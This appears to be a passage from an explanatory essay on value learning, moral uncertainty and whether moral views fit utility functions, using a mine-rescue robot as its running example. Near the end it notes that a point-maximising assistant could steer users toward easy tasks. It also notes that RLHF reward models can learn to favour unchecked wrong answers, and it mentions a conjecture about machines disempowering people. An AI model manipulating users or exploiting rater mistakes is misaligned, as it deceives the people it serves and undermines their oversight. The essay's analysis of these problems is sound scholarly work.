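According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues instead learned the planner from data in 2019, in a separate step from the reward function, and found significant practical difficulties. Researchers could also look inside the decision-maker. If the poker player were a computer program, an engineer could check whether it estimated its chances from the cards or from the opponent's confidence. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain have no such names.

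### Asking people directly

The theorem also covers what Alice says if a machine asks her what she values, because speech is a kind of behaviour. If she says she regrets not buying the nets, she may mean it or may only want to seem generous.

Asking people about their values is still an improvement on inferring them from behaviour. The assumption that people usually mean what they say is much easier to defend than the assumption that they act in their own best interests, and it can be checked in simple cases. Alice can also say that she is unsure, which her spending does not reveal. But her answers may be unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions affected how people described their values.

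Alice cannot report a conclusion she has not reached. The machine could offer her arguments and see which ones persuade her, but it would then influence the evidence it learns from.

### Learning a moral theory from other people

Children face a similar problem, because they see only a few people's choices and have to work out principles that apply to everyone. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how they might do it. In the model, a person's utility depends on their own welfare and on the welfare of others. The weight that person i gives to person j's welfare is

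α_ij = φ_ij + Σ_p w_p × f_p(i, j)

Here f_p is 1 if the two people have relationship p and 0 otherwise, w_p is the moral weight of that relationship, and φ_ij is any personal attachment that the principles don't explain. One of the six principles covers a person's own welfare. The other five cover relatives, members of one's group, people one exchanges favours with, members of a wider cooperative community, and everyone. If someone gives a weight of 0.3 to relatives, 0.1 to group members and 0.1 to everyone, a sister in the same group gets a total weight of at least 0.5, and a stranger from outside the group gets 0.1.

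The learner infers these weights by hierarchical Bayesian inference. It assumes that each person's weights vary around their group's norm, and it estimates the norm and the individual weights together. After observing a few people help their relatives, it can predict how another member of the group will treat a cousin it has not observed before.

The learner then sets its own weights in two ways. In external alignment, it moves closer to the values of people it cares about. In internal alignment, it adjusts its principles to fit its attachments. For example, Huck Finn's principles give Jim little weight, but Huck becomes fond of him. Huck can reduce this conflict by giving more weight to everyone.

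Internal alignment partly answers the objection that a learner can only copy values that people already have. In simulations with 20 agents in two groups, every agent initially favoured relatives and its own group. When 25% of agents in each generation formed a new attachment to a randomly chosen agent, the more impartial principles became dominant after three generations. When agents formed attachments mostly to those they met often, this took around ten generations. Without internal alignment, the agents' principles changed little or not at all.

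However, the new values may not be better. In the same model, a learner that comes to hate one outsider gives less weight to everyone. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues offer an account of how moral views change, but their simulations cannot show which changes are improvements.

The model also relies on normative assumptions, since it gives the learner the six principles and assumes that people choose by a version of Boltzmann rationality. It measures all welfare on one scale and leaves out prohibitions such as a ban on killing, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues hope to add. The learner's probabilities are about which weights other people have, not which weights are correct. Treating these probabilities as moral credences would mean inferring truth from popularity, which is also what made survey shares questionable.

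Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that machines could learn values in this way, and could learn faster by asking people about ambiguous cases. Such a machine would need far less data than one that learned the value of each person separately. Its designer would still have to decide whom it should initially care about, because those people's values shape its own.

### Inferring values from other values

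Machines will also face situations in which nobody's behaviour can guide them. De Font-Reaulx argues that machines can infer many values from other values. He has never met the French president's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things that nearly everyone values, such as health.

In his proposal, the value of an outcome o is its intrinsic value r(o) plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

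V(o) = r(o) + Σ_i Impact(o, x_i)

Suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she believes it lowers her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. If having flu has a utility of −100 for her and vaccination has no value in itself, getting vaccinated is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program might record only that she finds vaccination rewarding. It would then keep arranging vaccinations after she had become immune, whereas a program that recorded her aim of avoiding flu would stop.

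Sotala gives a legal example of why the reasons for valuing something matter. American law traditionally held that a landowner controlled the space above the land to an indefinite height, which would have made every flight across the country a series of trespasses. Congress and the Supreme Court limited the right after the invention of the aeroplane. A machine given only the information that landowners valued the old rule could not have determined whether the new one deprived them of anything important.

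De Font-Reaulx's method is promising for predicting how people would react to new technologies or disasters. But it requires some correct values to start from and information about what the person believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour only partly identifies an agent's model of the world, so beliefs are uncertain for much the same reason as rewards. The method helps least with basic moral disagreements. A utilitarian and a deontologist who agree about every consequence of bringing down the mine roof may still disagree about the intrinsic value of not killing, and no further reasons can settle that disagreement.

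### What training on human feedback takes from this

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shares its central idea with IRL, since both infer a reward function from human choices. The reward model in RLHF usually assumes that a person who compares two answers is Boltzmann-rational:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows that both demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action only partly identify a reward function. In this formula, for example, adding ten points to every answer to one question does not change the predicted choices. This is harmless when a model chooses between answers to the same question. The assumption about the raters matters more. If people approve a wrong answer because they had no time to check it,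 the formula treats their mistake as a preference, and the reward model learns to favour such answers.

RLHF normally produces one reward model, not a set of moral theories with a credence in each. If 60% of raters prefer a utilitarian answer and 40% a deontological one, the reward model learns a modest preference for the utilitarian answer. It would learn the same preference if every rater were torn between the two and chose the utilitarian answer 60% of the time. RLHF also does not usually try to separate what raters want from their errors, or to infer anyone's deeper goals from their daily lives.

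Unlike the learner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, language models train on vast amounts of text in which people explain each other's motives, excuse some mistakes and condemn others. A model trained on this text is unlikely to conclude that Alice ate out because she wanted children to catch malaria. The theorem still holds, because the text supplies the normative assumptions that behaviour alone could not. Developers choose to trust that text, so their models also learn the writers' mistaken assumptions.

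## Whether moral values fit into a utility function

Most methods described so far store each moral view as a set of numbers and then combine them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees suitable numbers only for a view whose ranking of risky options satisfies all four axioms, and many widely held moral views break at least one. A compromise between views can also break an axiom that each view satisfies separately. For example, majority voting among three theories with consistent rankings can produce a cycle.

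### Options that nobody can rank

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, questions this with a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his elderly mother, and he finds neither option better. If the options were equal, the offer of a slightly more useful posting would be enough to make him join up, but in fact he would probably still be torn. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal.

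*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, in which someone must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The paper also cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

A minority of philosophers hold that all hard choices are hard only because we don't know which option is better. If they are right, credences can represent the student's difficulty. Wang disagrees, because the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. In the mine case, a panel of ethicists might be certain that killing is worse than failing to prevent a death, and equally certain that no exact ratio between the two is correct. Spreading credence over several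 ratios would then misrepresent the panel's view.

The main argument against incomplete preferences resembles the usual defence of transitivity. Suppose the student has a good posting. He has no preference between it and staying at home, so he may give it up. He also has no preference between staying at home and a slightly worse posting, so he may accept that one. Each step seemed acceptable, but he has ended up worse off. Gustafsson, who once defended My Favourite Theory, uses trades like these to argue for completeness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a reply that Thornley gave in 2023, that an agent can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The student's decisions then depend on which options he has already turned down, which some theorists consider a fault. It still seems a smaller fault than inventing a rate for trading his mother's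 interests against his country's.

### A ban that no finite number can express

Continuity fails for absolute prohibitions. Take the rule "never kill, then maximise welfare", and suppose that it forbids any action with a chance of killing someone when a safe alternative exists. An action is certain to save five lives but has a probability p of killing an innocent person. If a killing counts as K lost lives, a utility function rejects the action only if 5 − pK is below 0, so K must be greater than 5/p:

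p = 1 in 100: K must exceed 500

p = 1 in a million: K must exceed 5 million

p = 1 in a trillion: K must exceed 5 trillion

Since p can be as small as one likes, no finite K is large enough for every p. In the axiom's terms, letting the five die ranks between saving them without killing anyone and killing someone. But no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good as the middle one, because the gamble is better than letting the five die when p is 0 and worse whenever p is above 0.

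A designer could use two scores, as in lexicographic planning, and compare welfare only when the options carry the same risk of killing. Real options almost never do, so welfare would hardly ever affect the robot's decisions. If one route through the mine has a 0.0000010 chance of killing someone and another has a 0.0000011 chance, the robot takes the first, however many lives the second would save. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, still recommend such scores for one purpose, ranking obedience to a shutdown command above any task.

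A more moderate deontologist might allow risks below a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a problem with this using a case by Jackson and Smith. Two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. It is permissible to kill a deliberate attacker but not an innocent person. If each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent and the threshold is 10%, the marksman may shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one of the two is innocent is 1 − 0.94² = 11.6%, so shooting both with a single bullet is forbidden, even though it has the same results as two permissible shots.

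Some deontologists reply that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. The marksman may then shoot both skiers. However, this version implies that exposing a thousand people to a 9.9% risk, which would probably kill about 99 of them, is better than exposing one person to a 10.1% risk.

### Fairness and risk

Independence conflicts with some ideas about fairness. Suppose two equally injured miners, Ana and Ben, need the only oxygen mask, and giving it to either would be equally good. Independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than handing the mask to Ana. Many people think the toss is better because it gives Ben a chance. But if utility depends only on who gets the mask, the toss can't have a higher expected utility, because each result has the same utility u and the toss has 0.5u + 0.5u = u. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967.

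Some attitudes to risk also break the axiom. A rescuer might prefer saving three people for certain to an 80% chance of saving four, because she wants to be sure that somebody gets out. When nothing is certain, she might prefer a 20% chance of saving four to a 25% chance of saving three. If saving nobody is worth 0, these choices require

u(3) > 0.8 × u(4)

0.25 × u(3) < 0.2 × u(4)

Multiplying the second line by four gives u(3) < 0.8 × u(4), which contradicts the first. The second pair of gambles is a one-in-four chance of facing the first pair, so independence requires the same choice in both.

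The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem about recklessness. If someone endangers another person for no good reason and by luck no harm results, a deontologist may say that the act still violated the other person's rights. In expected utility theory, the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how probable the other outcomes were, so a harmless outcome has the same value whether the act was reckless or safe.

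### Eckersley's impossible ordering

Transitivity seems the hardest axiom to give up, but some attractive moral principles together imply a cycle. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, draws on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about populations of different sizes. He had in mind machines whose decisions affect who will live or be born, such as systems that allocate medical resources. The simplest of the theorems uses four conditions, which a comparison of four worlds can illustrate:

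| World | Population | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | The same 1,000, plus 999,000 others | 101 for the first group, 1 for the others |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 3 |

- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a world worse. World 2 is therefore at least as good as World 1.
- *Inequality aversion.* If the worse-off group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to be equal at a level slightly above that group's. World 3 is therefore at least as good as World 2, assuming that 999,000 people are enough.
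- *Egalitarian dominance.* If two worlds have equally many people, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better. World 4 is therefore better than World 3.
- *Quality.* Some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living. If World 1 is such a population, it is at least as good as World 4.

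World 4 is therefore better than World 3, which is at least as good as World 2, which is at least as good as World 1, which is at least as good as World 4. No complete and transitive ordering can satisfy all four conditions.

The theorem rules out a utility function that satisfies all four intuitions, but utility functions for populations still exist if they violate at least one. Total welfare rises from 100,000 in World 1 to 3 million in World 4, so a total utilitarian rejects the quality condition. Average welfare falls from 100 in World 1 to 1.1 in World 2, so an average utilitarian rejects dominance addition.

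Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible for designers to choose which condition to drop while there is so little agreement. Learning from people would not help, because supervisors who compared the worlds two at a time might endorse every step of the cycle. The theorem also applies to exchange rates and moral parliaments. He proposes that machines in high-stakes settings should have uncertain objectives, and describes two kinds.

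One alternative is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of options unranked. Eckersley proves that such an ordering must leave at least two of the four steps undecided. If it left only the quality condition undecided, the other three steps would still imply that World 4 is better than World 1, which contradicts the quality condition.

Another way to represent moral uncertainty is with a probability distribution over complete orderings. Every complete ordering breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1. At least one condition must therefore have a probability of 1/4 or more of being broken. For a cycle of n steps, this minimum is 1/n.

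The second proposal is close to ordinary moral uncertainty. However, if the machine gives each ordering a utility function and maximises the weighted average, it has a single complete ordering again, which must break one of the conditions. To keep the uncertainty, the machine needs a different decision rule. Eckersley suggests that it could take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision.

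He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful machines with uncertain objectives will not disempower people unless those people threaten a wide range of objectives. This cannot hold for every kind of uncertainty, because a machine with a mixture utility that it can never resolve, as in the case of Yudkowsky's sealed coin, behaves exactly like a machine that is certain of its objective.

### Keeping every weighting open

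The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a way to choose without settling how much each value counts. His *Hard Choices* (1986) gives the example of someone who is obliged to repay a debt and can do so in cash or by check. By the standard of this obligation, both are better than not repaying, but it leaves open whether one is better than the other or they are equally good.

London and Mohseni explain how Levi applies this idea to conflicting values. The agent identifies the values that matter to the decision and considers every possible weighting of them. An option is admissible if it is best under at least one weighting. If several options are admissible, the agent applies further, second-order values to choose among them, and repeats the procedure if those values conflict too. Levi calls the whole ordered system a value structure.

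Suppose Sartre's student can also do part-time resistance work near his home:

| Option | Value for his country | Value for his mother |
|---|---|---|
| Join the Free French | 1 | 0 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 1 |
| Part-time resistance work | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If his mother has a weight of m and his country has a weight of 1 − m, joining scores 1 − m, staying scores m, and part-time work always scores 0.45. Part-time work is inadmissible because either joining or staying scores at least 0.5 at every weighting. If he could only choose between part-time work and joining, both would be admissible, because part-time work scores higher when m is above 0.55 and joining scores higher when m is below 0.55. Part-time work would also be admissible if the only alternative were staying at home, because it scores higher when m is below 0.45.

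No utility function produces this pattern. If part-time work is as good a choice as joining when those are the only two options, and as good as staying when those are the only two, then all three must have the same utility, and part-time work should remain acceptable when all three are available. Levi accepts that no utility function fits, since he thinks a rational act has to be admissible but need not be optimal. The student could do better by both values, in expectation, by tossing a coin between joining and staying, so the rule is less harsh on compromises than it may seem.

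Weights may be left open because there is no time to set them or because no correct weighting exists. London and Mohseni add a moral reason for leaving them open, since some trade-offs may be possible but wrong to make. In Kantian ethics, things have a price, meaning that some amount of another thing can replace them, but persons have a dignity that nothing else can replace.

This conflicts with standard policy analysis. Suppose each of a million people would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. On average one of them would otherwise die, so an agency that relies on these payments values preventing a death at $10 million. Eckersley notes that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses a measure of this kind. A Kantian who rejects it still has to decide when to drive a car or open a mine. *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty* proposes that some risks to persons are morally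 insignificant, so an agent can accept them for a material benefit without putting a price on anyone. The proposal is sensible for everyday decisions, but many insignificant risks can add up to a significant one, so it would have to avoid the problem of the two skiers.

### Preferences that people never had

If values are incommensurable, data about people's choices can mislead a machine even when nobody makes a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues consider a rational person who has two values and must always pick one of two options. She weighs the values slightly differently each time, so she sometimes picks one option and sometimes the other, and the machine treats the variation as random error.

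If Sartre's student had to answer repeatedly and chose each option half the time, the Boltzmann formula would give both options the same utility. A slight improvement to one option, such as a warmer uniform, would then decide the choice of a machine acting for him. Benavoli and colleagues also prove that deferring to such a person is never the best choice for a machine with no uncertainty about her utility, because she seems unreliable. If the machine lets people say that they cannot compare two options, deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting alone. Wang doubts that this would work in large surveys, because respondents would have to distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones and from ones they were unsure about.

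Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong starting point. People evaluate options using concepts such as honesty and health, then try to combine these judgements before deciding. Sometimes they cannot combine them, but a utility function assumes that they always can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning machines with standards that suit a role, such as being a good assistant, and that the people affected could agree on.

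Wang replies that the standards for a role can conflict too. A good nurse should be both honest and kind, but may have to choose between them. This is fair, although standards can still rule out many options that preferences alone would allow. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) extends the critique to methods that try to include many viewpoints, which still treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

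*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further, using Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure to conclude that any weighted sum suppresses real conflicts arbitrarily. It argues that no weighting can resolve every conflict without sacrificing something important. This does not establish that conclusion, because every hard decision sacrifices something, even when people can rank the options. The small-improvement test gives better evidence for incommensurability because it distinguishes painful choices from choices between options that can't be ranked.

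### The case for keeping utility functions

Defenders can answer several of these objections. A large finite weight on killing works like a ban in nearly every real decision. If a killing counts as a billion deaths, the robot will not save five people when doing so carries a risk above one in 200 million of killing someone. Below that, it departs from the absolute rule, but few deontologists would forbid such a small risk, since they already allow people to drive friends to the airport, which also carries a small risk of killing someone.

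The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which the ban on killing innocent people is absolute when the killing is certain. However many lives an action saves, their total value stays below 100, while killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify a certain killing, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of killing of just under 10%. The drawback is that saving more lives adds very little value once the total is near the cap, so an agent that had already rescued a million people would refuse to put them at even slight risk to save millions more.

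Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that the central principles of simple decision theory should not put deontologists off, but thinks the theory needs changes elsewhere, for example to permit people to favour their own interests when this is morally worse overall.

A defender of independence can describe outcomes more fully. "Ana gets the mask after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ana gets the mask because the robot chose her", so it can have a higher utility. Utilities over whole histories can also reflect promises, motives and reckless risks.

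*A fungibility theorem* also gives defenders a positive argument. Like Riedener's theorem, it combines the axioms with a Pareto condition, but it applies them to an agent whose own values conflict, such as its family's welfare and that of all mammals. An agent that satisfies them must act as if it maximised a weighted sum of its values. This strengthens the case for a mixture utility against other complete rankings. Someone who rejects completeness can still reject this argument, because the proof assumes completeness, and the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

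The most general defence is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The greedy description of Alice relied on this by assigning a utility of 1 to whatever she did and 0 to everything else. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even an agent that does nothing can count as a maximiser. So can one that keeps losing money by trading in circles.

The last example undermines the defence. Defenders of the axioms use such losing trades to show that breaking an axiom is irrational. If the agent that makes these trades also counts as a maximiser, the axioms rule nothing out, and we learn nothing about a moral view by saying that it fits a utility function.

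These trivial functions are also useless for handling moral uncertainty. Suppose utilitarianism gives 1 to bringing down the mine roof and 0 to doing nothing, and strict deontology does the reverse. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, the robot brings down the roof. If utilitarianism had a credence of only 0.4, the robot would leave the roof alone, even with a thousand miners in the lower gallery. MEC then gives the same result as My Favourite Option, which picks the option most likely to be right, because the utilities no longer reflect how much is at stake.

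A more careful defence would allow a finer description only where the moral view gives a reason for it. This would allow for a fair toss, since people who care about fairness can explain why it matters, but not for a preference for going round in circles. This seems the right way to use the theorem, but someone must make a moral judgement about which differences count before applying the axioms. Functions over whole histories are also harder to learn from behaviour, and most are too complex for any machine to maximise exactly.

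### When a machine must still act

A machine with a partial ordering needs a way to detect that it faces an unranked choice. It could contain several reward models with slightly different weights and prefer one option to another only when every model ranks that option higher. Listing the options that no other option beats on every value is not enough. Wang points out that this list would include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because having the cake is better on one value.

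For the mine robot, three models might count a killing as equal to three, four or seven unprevented deaths. If two miners are in the lower gallery, all three models favour leaving the roof alone. If eight are there, all three favour bringing it down. With five miners, the models disagree, and they still disagree if a sixth miner is added, so the choice passes the small-improvement test. The designer must still set the range at three to seven, and the robot's behaviour will change abruptly at its edges. Wang offered this as a concept and did not test it.

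Eckersley lists several responses for an agent that detects it is torn between options. It could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, search for a clearly better action, treat the options as equal, or do research that might settle the matter. He considers none of them ideal. In the mine example, doing nothing is one of the disputed options. Asking for supervision takes time, so a driverless car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be dangerous.

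Choosing at random seems acceptable when deciding between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, but inappropriate for Sartre's student. Wang distinguishes picking an option from resolving the choice, which people do by deliberating until they form a preference. A machine could resolve a choice this way only if it could change its own objectives, and people might not want to give it that power.

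Random choices can also go wrong over many steps. A robot that tossed a coin every minute to decide where to dig might start towards one trapped group, turn back towards another and reach neither in time. Thornley's rule would help if the robot remembered which options it had given up. Once it had picked a group, it would keep digging towards that group, much as if it had preferred it from the start.

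Gaps in a machine's preferences can be useful. Suppose an assistant earns 10 points for an easy task and 1 for a hard one, and maximises its total. It has a reason to steer its user towards easy requests, just as the child in the career example had a reason to ask the parent who would say "banker". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant complete preferences among ways of doing the tasks it receives, but none between histories in which it receives different tasks. It would then work hard at each task but have no reason to influence which task it gets next. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

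The designer has to supply a default for emergencies. The mine robot could report that its models conflict, ask its operators what to do and keep looking for another way to stop the water. If nobody answers before the gallery floods, it must follow the default. If the default is to leave the roof alone, the outcome for the five miners is the same as if the robot had counted a killing as worse than five deaths.
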